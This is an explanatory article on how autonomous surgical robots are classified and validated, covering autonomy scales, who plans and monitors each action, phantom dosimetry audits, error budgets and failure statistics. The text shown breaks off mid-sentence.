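# Validating autonomous systems whose performance exceeds what human supervisors can check: the case of surgical robots

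## What surgical robots do on their own and why a surgeon cannot check it

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. Most of the robots in hospitals work by teleoperation: a surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the machine reproduces these movements with thin instruments inside the patient. The best known is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Its latest version has far more computing power than the one before and can pass some of the force on the instruments back to the surgeon's hands. The surgeon still controls the camera and instruments and remains responsible for the procedure (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

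Other machines cut, drill or irradiate tissue themselves. An autonomous surgical robot is a machine that chooses or carries out at least one action on tissue without a person steering each movement. This broad definition includes a machine that mills a cavity exactly where the surgeon drew it on a scan, even though the surgeon made every medical decision.

Validating a medical machine means gathering evidence that it works safely and as intended in the patients who will depend on it. Much of that evidence is easy to get with teleoperation, because a trained expert makes each movement and immediately sees its effect. An autonomous robot makes the movements itself, and the expert often cannot tell by watching whether a given movement was right, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

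### Teleoperation and autonomy

News coverage can blur the difference between robots that surgeons control and robots that act on their own. In July 2026, surgeons operated humanoid robots to remove pigs' gallbladders (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*). ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) presented the operations as a possible breakthrough for hospitals. The headline of Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, suggests that the robots worked alone, and readers learn only from the line beneath it that skilled surgeons controlled every movement from a distance. Because the robots made no decisions of their own, the operations provide evidence about surgeons working through unfamiliar hardware but none about autonomous decision-making.

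The 2013 article *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* (arthroplasty is joint replacement) sorts orthopaedic robots into passive, semiactive and active ones. A passive robot might hold a cutting guide in place while the surgeon prepares the bone with hand tools. With a semiactive robot, the surgeon moves the cutter, but the robot limits where the surgeon can cut. An active robot moves the cutter itself, and only this kind is autonomous.

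### Machines that already act on tissue

Active robots have milled bone for years. In knee replacement, the surgeon uses a scan to plan where the implant will sit, and a robotic arm with a rotating cutter then shapes the bone to fit it. In THINK Surgical's TSolution One, the arm makes the bone cuts autonomously, according to *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2021 study of the system. An earlier version was called ROBODOC.

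The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon first defines the cross-section of the prostate, the contours of the part to remove, and the angle and depth of the jet (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025, *At the cutting edge*). The machine cannot work outside those limits, and a surgeon supervises throughout. In hair transplantation, a camera-guided arm locates follicles and punches them out of the scalp one by one.

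Laser eye surgery follows the same pattern at a much finer scale. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea, and another reshapes the layer underneath. In robotic radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician watches. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give both examples and add the pacemaker and the implanted defibrillator, which sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. They conclude that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous.

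For these devices they are probably right. But the surgical examples are programmed, as Gumbs and colleagues themselves note, which means that people worked out in advance what the machine would do. The tissue also moves very little, because a clamp holds the bone still and the eye is docked. Khanna and colleagues find that most of the autonomous robots with US approval work on hard tissue, and that their procedures need less complicated handling than keyhole surgery on soft organs. Bowel slides, bleeds and changes shape when an instrument pulls on it, so a plan made an hour earlier may no longer fit.

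### Why watching is not enough

Some errors are too small to see or feel. Studies of knee replacement commonly count a leg as an outlier if its alignment misses the target by 3° or more. On a bone surface 60 millimetres wide, a 3° tilt puts one edge about 3 millimetres too high or too low, and a half-degree tilt puts it off by about half a millimetre. A surgeon watching the spinning cutter will not notice half a millimetre, because there is no line on the bone to compare the cutter with. The surgeon cannot feel the error either, because the robot is holding the cutter.

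Lasers also fire too fast for a person to check each pulse. If a laser fires 500 pulses a second and the operator needs a quarter of a second to react to something that looks wrong, about 125 more pulses reach the cornea before the laser stops. A stop button still limits the total damage, but the operator cannot use it to approve or reject individual pulses.

Other actions depend on data a person cannot interpret. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a well-documented example, tests robotic stitching on a research version of da Vinci. The researchers recorded 1,890 demonstrations in which people steered the robot through parts of a stitch on a practice pad, then trained neural networks to imitate them. One network picks the current step. Another uses the latest images from the endoscope and from two small cameras near the instruments' wrists to produce the next short series of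 movements. Each set of images, as recorded, contains more than 1.1 million pixels. An onlooker can see the needle turn but cannot tell from the pixels why it turned at that moment, and the software contains no written rule to compare the movement with.

In radiosurgery the data are easier to understand, but nobody sees the beam or feels the dose. A physicist can still check both by measuring them with a detector.

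The obstacles do not always occur together. A milling robot works slowly enough for a surgeon to halt it, even if the surgeon cannot judge the angle of the cut. SutureBot's best model took about three minutes per stitch, which leaves plenty of time to intervene, but the supervisor has no reason to step in until something has visibly gone wrong.

### Checking the plan, the action and the result

Even if no one can judge a robot's individual movements, a person may still be able to judge the plan beforehand or the result afterward. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study of active robotic knee replacement, describes the operation in enough detail to show where each check fits.

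Before the operation, the surgeon chooses the implant's design, size and position on CT images, and can inspect the resulting plan. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes planning software that lets the surgeon create the planned outcome and view it in three dimensions. There is no hurry at this stage, and a second surgeon can look at the same images.

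The robot needs registration, the step that matches the scan to the patient's actual position so that planned coordinates correspond to the right places on the bone. The surgical team fixes trackers to the thigh bone and the shin bone, records landmarks on the exposed knee, and checks how well the real knee agrees with the virtual one before clamping the knee to the robot. If the registration is off by two millimetres, the robot can follow its path perfectly and cut the correct shape two millimetres from where it belongs, and the cutter's motion will look normal.

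The surgeon supervises the milling to protect the soft tissue around the joint and to see that bone debris comes away. A person can check both by eye, but not whether the cutter is within half a millimetre of its planned path. For that, the surgeon depends on the machine's own measurements.

Surgeons can still abandon a robotic procedure at any stage. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, a systematic review from 2022, includes a series by Chun and colleagues in which surgeons abandoned 22 robotic knee procedures with ROBODOC: two during planning, five after anaesthesia but before the first incision, five after exposing the joint, and ten after milling had begun. In those last ten cases, the robot had already irreversibly removed some bone.

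The surgeon can again inspect at least part of the result by inserting trial implants and testing the balance of the ligaments and other soft tissue before cementing the final implants. If the robot has removed too little bone, the surgeon can remove more, but removing too much is harder to correct. Researchers can also measure what the robot did. *Simultaneous Evaluation of Bone Cut and Implant Placement Accuracy*, a 2024 study of TSolution One, examined both the cuts and the position of the implants. Both matter because an implant can sit badly on an accurate cut. None of these checks shows how the patient will walk in ten years.

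The checks available are different for other machines. After radiosurgery, the plan can be checked at once, but the effect on the tumour takes weeks or months to appear. Anyone can look at a finished stitch and pull on it, but a learned suturing system may have very little plan to inspect. SutureBot's plan consists of two points that a person marks on the image to show where the needle should go in and come out. The network produces everything between them as it goes along.

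### What "superhuman" means

People who call a surgical robot superhuman usually mean that it beats surgeons on a narrow measure, most often consistency. That is little evidence that the robot is better at surgery as a whole. ROBODOC reduced the share of knees that missed their alignment target by 3° or more, compared with conventional methods, according to earlier studies cited in *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*. But in at least one comparison, by Jeon and colleagues in 2019, the tourniquet stayed on the leg 45 minutes longer in robotic operations, according to *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*. Liow and colleagues describe TSolution One's positioning as consistently accurate, but they found little long-term, high-quality evidence that robotic knee replacement works better for patients.

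SutureBot does not reach even the narrow kind of superhuman performance. Haworth and colleagues call their work exploratory research "with performance well below that of expert surgeons". Their best model, a fairly small one called ACT, completed 3 of 10 stitches without help. It picked up the needle in 9 of 10 attempts, drove it through the pad in 8, pulled it free in 4 and tied the knot in 9. The low success rate at pulling the needle free would be enough on its own to make most stitches fail. If the four steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all of them is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 26 percent, close to what the team saw.

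When the needle did go in, it landed on average 1.5 millimetres from the target. The team measured this with marks in ultraviolet ink, which were invisible while the robot worked and were revealed under a lamp afterwards. With instruments the robot had not used in training, the average error fell to 1.1 millimetres, but the robot picked up the needle only once in ten attempts and completed no stitches. With ten trials per condition, the smaller error may well be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the precision figure would still have concluded that the new instruments did not hurt the robot's performance.

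### Where practice stands in late 2026

Preplanned autonomous action is routine in a few specialties, such as eye surgery and radiosurgery. In orthopaedics, companies are now trying to extend it from milling cutters to faster saws. MedTech Dive reported that in 2025 Monogram Technologies, an American firm, tested an autonomous saw-based knee robot on a living patient for the first time, in a trial in India. The trial was to cover 102 knee replacements, with three months of follow-up. One operation provides almost no evidence of how often the robot fails, even if the first was "flawless", as Monogram's founder said.

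The implant maker Zimmer Biomet (2025) bought Monogram in October 2025 and spoke of a path to the first fully autonomous robot in orthopaedics. Active robots have been milling bone for a long time, so whether this one would be the first depends heavily on what "fully autonomous" means. US regulators had by then cleared only a semi-autonomous version, and ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Adds to String of Enabling Technology Deals* puts the launch of the autonomous one in late 2027 or early 2028. On November 6, 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced what it called a new technology category, "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", but a hospital cannot tell from that name which movements the machine makes alone.

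Learned autonomy on soft tissue is further from use in patients. Nordqvist describes a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that found advanced demonstrations only in animals and in tissue outside the body. STAR, a robot that stitches bowel, has operated on live pigs. SRT-H, which learned gallbladder removal partly from videos of surgeons, has worked on organs outside the body, which do not bleed or move with breathing.

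## Establishing which decisions the machine makes alone

Before testing a surgical robot, an assessor has to know which decisions it makes alone. Suppose a knee robot follows its cutting plan to within half a millimetre. That result covers most of what the machine contributes if the surgeon drew up the plan. But if software did, the test leaves out the machine's most important decision, where the implant should go, and a robot that accurately carried out a bad plan would pass.

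Most of the literature describes this division of labour with a single level of autonomy, usually from 0 to 5, based on how much of the deciding and acting the machine does. But researchers have given the same machines very different levels, and the reasons for the disagreement are more useful to an assessor than the levels themselves.

### The six-level scale and its revisions

The usual starting point is the editorial *Medical robotics*, in which Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that self-driving cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none. They proposed six levels to start a discussion. A different group, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), still uses these levels in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* and adds that no robot has reached the highest one.

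In the 2017 scale, a person controls the robot continuously at level 1 but not at level 2. At level 2 the surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go, then watch the robot sew and intervene if necessary. At level 3 the robot proposes strategies and a person selects or approves one. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions itself under a doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one.

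*Autonomy for Surgical Robots* (Haidegger, 2019) adapted the scale to surgery and to the standards then in preparation. At level 3, "supervised autonomy", the robot completes a large part of the operation and makes minor decisions while a person follows what is happening. At level 4, it carries out a complete procedure from a plan approved by a person, who can then only press the emergency stop. The robot must be able to finish even if nobody answers its request for help.

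Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) drew on both versions and on comments from surgeons to produce a third, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. LASR uses the same numbers as the 2017 scale but defines the levels differently.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (LASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot follows the user's commands, as in teleoperation | No robot takes part |
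| 1 | The robot guides or assists while a person keeps continuous control | The surgeon directly controls every movement, as in teleoperation |
| 2 | A person starts a specific task and the robot performs it | The robot performs a preprogrammed action, using information the surgeon supplies |
| 3 | The robot generates strategies and a person selects or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out |
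| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot generates plans and picks the best, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish without help |
| 5 | The robot performs an entire operation with no person needed | The robot plans and completes the whole operation without approval or help |

### Levels of the robots on the US market

Lee and colleagues used LASR to grade the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots cleared for new features in those years. They screened 37,981 database records, read 6,445 full-text reports and grouped 1,620 of these by device, which left 49 robots. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

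One of those three is TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip replacements. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3 because, by their account, its software generates a plan for the patient's anatomy and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. ARTAS iX, a hair-transplant robot made by Venus Concept, tracks the follicles in camera images, adjusts for the patient's movements, and aligns itself with each follicle to harvest it at a suitable angle. Biobot's Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes where to take samples from a prostate. The doctor can change the proposal, and the robot then positions a needle guide and a stopper.

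ARTAS and Mona Lisa first gained clearance in 2011, and TSolution One in 2015. The highest level of autonomy on the market therefore did not rise during the years the review covers, although the number of level 2 robots increased.

The counts should be read with caution because a single researcher screened the records and relied on FDA summaries and the websites of manufacturers and distributors. Some of the evidence about what a robot decides is therefore the seller's own description. The review also excludes radiation robots because they make no incision, which removes one of the clearest cases of autonomous action on tissue. Each robot is assigned the level of its most autonomous feature. Senhance, a system for keyhole surgery, is at level 2 for features such as automatic camera control. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue, is also at level 2, so the level alone does not show which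 of them acts on the patient on its own.

### Why the same robot gets different levels

Even teleoperation has no agreed level. Yang and colleagues place it at level 0 and Lee and colleagues at level 1, so the da Vinci robot's level depends on which scale is used. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a 2021 review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, puts every commercially available platform at level 0. Its illustrations of those platforms include AquaBeam, which it elsewhere calls a commercial solution for removing prostate tissue.

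*Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2024) assigns a level of autonomy to each milestone in its timeline. ROBODOC is at level 0 for preparing a thigh bone in 1992 and level 2 for knee replacement in 2000, and its successor, TSolution One, is at level 3. Da Vinci is at level 0 in 2000 and level 2 in 2005, when surgeons first used it to remove tumours from the base of the tongue. Surgeons steered da Vinci both times, so level 2 is hard to defend under any of the definitions.

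The classifications differ most on machines that already treat patients. Gumbs and colleagues, in their 2026 perspective, place both autonomous bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, because a machine rather than a surgeon's hand removes the bone or reshapes the cornea. Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3. LASR reserves level 4 for robots that also generate surgical plans and choose the best one. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the laser's parameters and the laser then runs a programmed sequence, which matches LASR's description of level 2 almost exactly.

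Gumbs himself used a stricter definition in *Artificial Intelligence Surgery* (Gumbs, Frigerio and colleagues, 2021), which described level 4 as automated medical decision-making under a doctor's control. A laser that follows preset parameters makes no medical decision in any ordinary sense, so it probably would not have reached level 4 under that definition. The 2026 ratings are closer to Haidegger's level 4, where a person approves the plan and then can only stop the machine. But Haidegger also considers how much of the operation the robot performs, and places image-guided bone drilling at level 2 because it is one task among many.

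A surgical robot's autonomy level can depend on who acts on the tissue, who chooses the plan, or how much of the operation the robot covers. Bone milling scores high on the first criterion, low or middling on the second, and in between on the third. People who rate it level 2 and people who rate it level 4 agree on the facts about the robot but use different criteria.

TSolution One's place at level 3 also depends on a factual claim, that its software generates the plan. In the clinical accounts of active knee replacement, however, the surgeon chooses the implant and its position. If the software only works out the cuts that fit those choices, the surgeon supplies the information and the robot belongs at LASR's level 2. Under LASR, a level 3 robot should also keep monitoring the operation and updating its strategy, but the features that Lee and colleagues list for TSolution One include neither.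 On this evidence, level 2 seems the better fit.

Definitions also change when later papers restate them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, describes LASR's level 3 as the ability to perform entire tasks, such as suturing, under supervision, but none of the three cleared robots at that level sutures.

### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed a finer method with robotics experts from the standards body ISO. It appears in the IEC's technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), usually known as IEC/TR 60601-4-1. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) summarises the method as describing a system through four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The assessor determines whether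 a person or the machine performs each function. The report's annexes cover three ways of recording the answers (in words, as yes or no, or with weights) and give worked examples, including a machine for reshaping bone.

Lee and colleagues define LASR using the same four verbs, but then combine the answers into a single level. An assessor can keep the answers separate.

Stating who performs each function also avoids an argument about vocabulary, because the answer doesn't depend on how "autonomous" is defined. The IEC defines the word as having full autonomy, which would exclude a milling robot that works from a surgeon's plan, and the committee recommends using it carefully. Attanasio and colleagues call a system automatic if its behaviour is completely predictable and it makes only small adjustments, and autonomous if it can replan when conditions change a lot. *The Advances in Computer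 Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* sets a lower threshold, calling a powered stapler automatic if it simply fires and autonomous if it measures the tissue and does not fire when the tissue is too thick. The label given to the stapler or the milling robot could therefore change with the author.

The technical report gives manufacturers guidance rather than requirements, and the committee wrote that it is not a basis for a test procedure or protocol. It helps an assessor decide what needs testing but does not include criteria for passing.

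### A worked example

The first example is a bone-milling robot that works as the clinical accounts of TSolution One describe. The second is a hypothetical system that places clips during gallbladder removal; the closest real system is SRT-H. In this operation, the surgeon uses small clips to close the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder before cutting both. In this example, the clipping system uses the same pair of neural networks as SutureBot, and the surgeon starts it and then watches.

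The assessor first defines what counts as an option, because the answer to which decisions the machine makes alone depends on that definition. For the milling robot, an option is a plan for which bone to remove. For the clipping system, it is a position for the next clip.

| Function | Bone-milling robot | Learned clipping system |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon, with software: the surgeon chooses the implant and its position, and the software works out the cuts | Machine: the networks derive the clip position from camera images |
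| Select | Surgeon, by approving the plan before the operation | Machine: it acts on its own result without asking |
| Execute | Machine | Machine |
| Monitor | Both: the machine measures its position, and the surgeon watches the soft tissue and bone debris | Surgeon, unless the designers add a separate check |

To establish whether the machine generates the plan, the assessor should look at what the planning software displays before the surgeon enters anything. If it opens with a proposed implant position, and surgeons usually accept the proposal, the machine is generating the plan, regardless of how the manual describes it. This check may not work for the clipping system, because the intended clip position may never exist as a separate item that anyone could inspect.

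*Select.* A surgeon using the milling robot can change or reject the plan days before the operation. The clipping system generates and selects a clip position in one calculation, so a person has no chance to choose. The designers could move selection entirely to the surgeon with a small change that makes the robot show its proposed clip position on the screen and wait for approval.

*Execute.* Here the two machines are identical. Anyone who classified them only by whose hand does the work would put them together.

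The *monitor* function includes checking that the movement follows the plan and that the plan is still right. The milling robot's trackers help with the first check, though they do not reveal a registration error. The clipping system continuously takes in new images, but it uses them to choose the next movement. This counts as monitoring only if some component can recognise that the clip is heading for the wrong duct and stop it. Until such a component exists, the surgeon does the monitoring alone.

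The completed table also shows that a single level cannot describe some systems. The clipping system performs one task within an operation, which suggests LASR's level 2, but its action is not preprogrammed and the surgeon does not supply the clip position. At levels 3 and 4 the surgeon approves a plan, but nobody approves one here. Level 5 requires no approval but covers the whole operation. A learned system that decides for itself how to perform a narrow task fits none of these descriptions, and many laboratories are now building such systems.

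### Whether a level says anything about risk

Lee and colleagues concede that their levels do not classify risk fully, because "risk is ultimately procedure-specific". Among their three level 3 robots, a mistake by ARTAS may waste a hair follicle, while one by TSolution One may leave a patient with a badly placed knee. Yang and colleagues similarly noted in 2017 that level 3 can mean very different things for a home-assistance robot and a surgical one.

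More autonomy may raise or lower risk. The IEC committee lists lower overall risk as one possible reason for adding autonomy. It also points to aviation, where designers often introduced automation to control risk, but investigators later found that it was a major contributor to some fatal accidents.

Nagy and Haidegger try to improve the autonomy scale by adding two more, each from 1 to 5, for the difficulty of the surroundings and of the task. Bone with little soft tissue involved is a level 3 environment, soft organs outside the body are level 4, and a living body with all its movements is level 5. Suturing is a level 4 task, and stopping acute bleeding is level 5. These scales separate milling from clipping much better than autonomy alone does, and they show that success on an organ on a bench does not carry over to a patient. But they measure difficulty rather than harm, so an assessor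 still needs a separate estimate of how bad each error would be. Closing a clip, for example, is a fairly simple movement, but closing it on the wrong duct can injure the patient for life.

The argument for using levels of autonomy is that they indicate whose competence needs testing. According to Nagy and Haidegger, at level 2 the surgeon has to recognise and deal with unexpected events, so the surgeon's supervision is essential. From level 3 upwards, the system has to recognise these events itself and either respond or ask the surgeon to take over, so its reaction time needs to be measured.

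This defence is sound, but it supports the four functions more than the levels. If the surgeon selects the plan, a test should include some bad plans and count how many surgeons reject them. If the machine selects the plan, the test has to cover its choices over the full range of anatomy it will meet. A reader can work out which test is needed directly from the table, but can do so from "level 3" only by knowing which scale the author used.

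Writing "surgeon" in a cell of the table assigns the job but does not show that a surgeon can do it. Lee and colleagues observe that current level 2 and level 3 robots control risk by making the surgeon review and decide on the machine's actions, which they doubt will be enough for more autonomous systems. It is already not enough for half-millimetre errors in milled bone, which no surgeon can see. The table therefore needs evidence for every human entry as well as every machine entry.

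### What the assessor should write down

*The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of how surgeons share control with machines, proposes that each automated function come with a declaration stating its operating domain, required conditions, uncertainty and failure modes, as well as the handover plan, who may override it and which supervisor is accountable. Nobody has yet validated the review's wider framework, and the list is a principle of good practice rather than a finding, but it is a sensible basis for a record with four entries.

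The first entry is the table of functions, filled in separately for each thing the robot does by itself. It should include the software version, because an update that adds automatic plan proposals moves a function from the surgeon to the machine without any visible change in the operating room.

The next step is to define the operating domain, which is the patients, anatomy, equipment and conditions for which the system has been shown to work. For a knee-milling robot, the domain might be adults having a first knee replacement, with no metal near the joint that would spoil the CT scan. The robot would use the implant models and cutters from the tests, with the leg clamped and the registration error below a stated limit. Each part of the definition should correspond to tested cases. "Patients who need a knee replacement" describes an intended market, and it would include people with old fractures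 or earlier implants whom the trials may have left out.

The handover conditions specify when control passes to the surgeon, how the machine signals the handover and what state it leaves the operation in. A milling robot might stop partway through because a tracker shifts or the bone moves in its clamp, and surgeons have abandoned ROBODOC operations after milling had begun. The record therefore has to state whether the cutter withdraws by itself, how the surgeon can tell which cuts are complete, and which hand tools must be in the room to finish the job.

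The last entry in the record should name one person as the supervisor for each operation, list what that person can see and stop, and state who takes over if they leave the room. "The surgical team" is too vague when a trainee is at the screen, a senior surgeon is next door and a company technician is running the software.

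## Defining failure and the number of operations needed to rule it out

Once assessors know which decisions a robot makes alone, they must define what counts as a wrong one. A clip on the wrong duct is plainly a failure, but it is less clear how to count a clip on the right duct two millimetres from the intended spot, or a case where the surgeon pressed stop just before the clip closed. Two teams that judge such cases differently could watch the same hundred operations and report different failure rates.

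The definition of failure also determines how many operations the test needs. Rare failures take many more operations to rule out than common ones, and the worst failures in surgery are usually rare.

### Accuracy, finished work and patient outcome

Geometric accuracy is the distance or angle between what the machine did and what the plan required. The quality of the finished work is whether the cut, stitch or implant works as intended, for example whether a stitched bowel holds fluid under pressure. Patient outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards, such as infection, pain, walking or survival. An engineer can measure accuracy in minutes, but an outcome may take years to appear, so developers often use a surrogate measure instead, a quantity such as stitch spacing that they expect to predict the outcome.

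That expectation can easily be wrong. A robot can place every stitch correctly and still tie the knots too loosely. A join that is watertight on the bench can leak days later if its blood supply is poor. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, give an example from colonoscopy. Software that points out polyps had scored well on detection, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that matter clinically. It also led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures.

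Even two measures of patient outcomes can lead to different conclusions about safety. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compared about 25,000 robotic gallbladder removals with a million conventional keyhole ones. Overall complication rates were almost identical, at 20.5 and 20.6 percent, but 0.7 percent of the robotic patients had a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair, against 0.2 percent of the others. Surgeons controlled these robots, but the figures still show that a broad measure can hide a difference in a rare, serious harm, because half a percentage point is a small part of a 20 percent total.

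Borrowing measures from surgical training does not solve the problem. Trainers validate a measure, such as how far the instruments travel, by checking whether it correlates with surgeons' experience. Nagy and Haidegger point out that years of practice do not apply to a robot, and that smooth or economical movement need not indicate good autonomous work. Identifying measures that do indicate it would require a population of autonomous robots of varying quality, which nobody has. They also warn that death rates can mislead even for human surgeons, because experts may accept sicker patients.

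For now, an assessor should ask for at least one measure of each kind, with the pass mark fixed before the test. If the surgeon takes over during the operation, stops the robot in time and finishes by hand, the patient's record shows a success, but the assessor should still count a failure of the autonomous function. Otherwise, a watchful surgeon will make an unsafe robot look safe.

### Replacing the eye with an instrument

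In radiosurgery, medical physicists check the invisible beam with a phantom, an artificial body part with dose detectors inside. A hospital treats the phantom as if it were a patient, and an outside organization compares the measured dose with the planned dose.

*Comprehensive end‐to‐end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* (Shaw, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 128 centres in Australia and New Zealand over six years. Stereotactic body radiotherapy applies the methods of radiosurgery to targets outside the head. The auditors mailed each centre a plastic model of a chest with lungs, a spine and a small lung tumour. The centre scanned the model, planned the treatment, ran its usual quality checks and delivered the dose with its own staff. Radiation-sensitive film and a small diamond detector measured the dose.

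To score the film, the auditors used a test called gamma analysis, which allows for small errors in both dose and position. In its usual form, a measured point passes if some point in the plan satisfies

(distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 5%)² ≤ 1.

The auditors failed a plan if fewer than 90 percent of its points passed, and they set separate limits for position and for the diamond detector. Across 782 plans, the pass rate was 96 percent for soft tissue and 90 percent each for the spine and the lung.

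The hospitals' own checks had approved all 782 plans, including the 60 that failed. Registration errors, in which the images taken on the treatment table were mismatched with the planning scan, were the most common cause and accounted for 22 of the failures. Repeating the treatment with the images correctly matched fixed all 22.

For radiosurgery of the head, *IROCHouston and MDAPL SRS Anthropomorphic Phantom Results* reports a pass rate of 81 percent across 269 American phantom tests, 32 of them on CyberKnife, which carries its radiation source on a robotic arm. Of the 50 failures, 19 showed up only on the film, 19 only on the separate dose detectors, and 12 on both, so an audit using either one alone would have missed more than a third of them.

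Pass rates also depend heavily on the tolerance. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* describes an older audit with 1,139 irradiations of a head-and-neck phantom, of which 82 percent passed with a dose tolerance of 7 percent, but only 69 percent would have passed with a tolerance of 5 percent.

Swiss results look better. Abdollahi, Boucenna and colleagues (2026), in *Dosimetric intercomparison for stereotactic radiotherapy of multiple brain metastases*, tested 30 plans from 24 departments on a water-filled, 3D-printed head. Measured doses were within about 4 percent of the plan, and within 1.2 percent for the five CyberKnife systems. But seven centres had repeated unsatisfactory first measurements, three because of identifiable human error and three for unclear reasons. On two machines, the first attempt was off by 7 to 8 percent. The published range therefore describes what the centres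 can achieve and would overstate how reliably they achieve it on the first attempt.

The detector's uncertainty has to be smaller than the errors it is meant to catch. Shaw and colleagues put the standard uncertainty of their film at 0.4 mm for position and 2.5 percent for dose. The position uncertainty is a fifth of the 2 mm tolerance, but the dose uncertainty is half of the 5 percent tolerance, so a machine with a 4 percent dose error might pass or fail by chance. The instrument also needs checking. When the auditors replaced their original film software, agreement with the plans generally improved, which suggests that some of the earlier errors came from the measurement.

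A good overall score can also hide an error in a critical place. With one method of calculating dose, the film measured about 10 percent more radiation in the spinal cord than the plan predicted. These plans could still pass because the cord covers so little of the film. The diamond detector did not show the error, but Shaw and colleagues trusted the film, partly because earlier work with other detectors had found the same thing. A detector that measures a single point can give a wrong reading if it is slightly misplaced where the dose changes steeply.

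The auditors supplied the target outlines, so the audit tested how well each centre planned and delivered a treatment to a given target, but not whether a doctor would have drawn the target correctly. A bone-milling robot can be tested the same way, by measuring the cut bone with an independent scanner and comparing the result with the plan. The robot's own trackers cannot serve as the reference, because an error in them would affect both the cut and the measurement.

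### How small errors combine

The error at the tissue comes from every step between the scan and the tool. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, their squares add:

total² = registration² + tracking² + tool position².

Suppose that, along one direction, a milling robot has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.8 mm from registration, 0.3 mm from tracking the bone and 0.4 mm from positioning the cutter. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.94 mm. If they also follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of operations will have an error within 1.85 mm. A manufacturer that tested only the cutter's positioning would have reported a 95 percent range of 0.8 mm.

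Halving the cutter error to 0.2 mm reduces the total error only to 0.88 mm, while halving the registration error reduces it to 0.64 mm, so a more precise arm is a poor investment for this robot.

The formula underestimates the total error if the errors share a cause. A loose tracker can push all three in the same direction, so that they add up to 1.5 mm. Registration usually happens once per operation, so every cut in that knee has the same registration error, and averaging over many cuts does not remove it. Rotation, as in a tilted bone cut, adds an error that grows with distance from the pivot.

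### When expert opinion is the only reference

No sensor inside the patient identifies which duct a clip is closing, so researchers usually test software that recognises anatomy against labels that experts have drawn on video frames. A score against those labels cannot establish that the software is better than the experts. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, for example, a perfect system scores 95 percent, while a system that copies the experts' mistakes scores 100 percent.

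Reinke and colleagues reviewed 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference to see how researchers handle such labels. Of these papers, 98 percent did not report how much the labellers disagreed, and only one gave confidence intervals. A simpler check of 89 papers from 2025 found no general improvement, and the share of papers that did not make clear whether the developers had kept the test data untouched rose from 37 to 74 percent.

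An assessor can do better by having several surgeons label each case separately, without seeing the machine's answer, and by publishing how often they disagree. The assessor should also score the contested cases separately, because they are often the difficult ones. For some patients, there may be a stronger reference than surgeons' labels. During gallbladder surgery, for example, an X-ray with dye in the bile ducts can show which duct is which. Surgeons took such images in only 7 percent of the 21,706 operations in *30-day Morbidity and Mortality After Cholecystectomy for Benign Gallbladder Disease (AMBROSE)*, by Wong, Wadhawan and colleagues, so a trial would have to add them.

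Averages can also mislead. Reinke and colleagues reanalysed programs that outline surgical instruments in video, scoring from 0 to 1 how well each outline overlapped the real instrument. The typical score fell by 0.34 when instruments crossed, but this drop did not show up in the overall average. When the researchers re-ranked the results of a similar contest, changing only how they averaged them, 80 percent of the alternative rankings had a different winner.

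The group, which included 92 experts, recommends setting thresholds in advance and tying them to clinical decisions. It also recommends defining failures that would rule out using the system regardless of its average performance. For the clipping robot, one such failure would be any attempt to clip the main bile duct. These recommendations are expert consensus, but the experiments on real surgical video provide good support for those about averaging and uncertainty.

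### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a robot completes *n* operations without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the operations are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:
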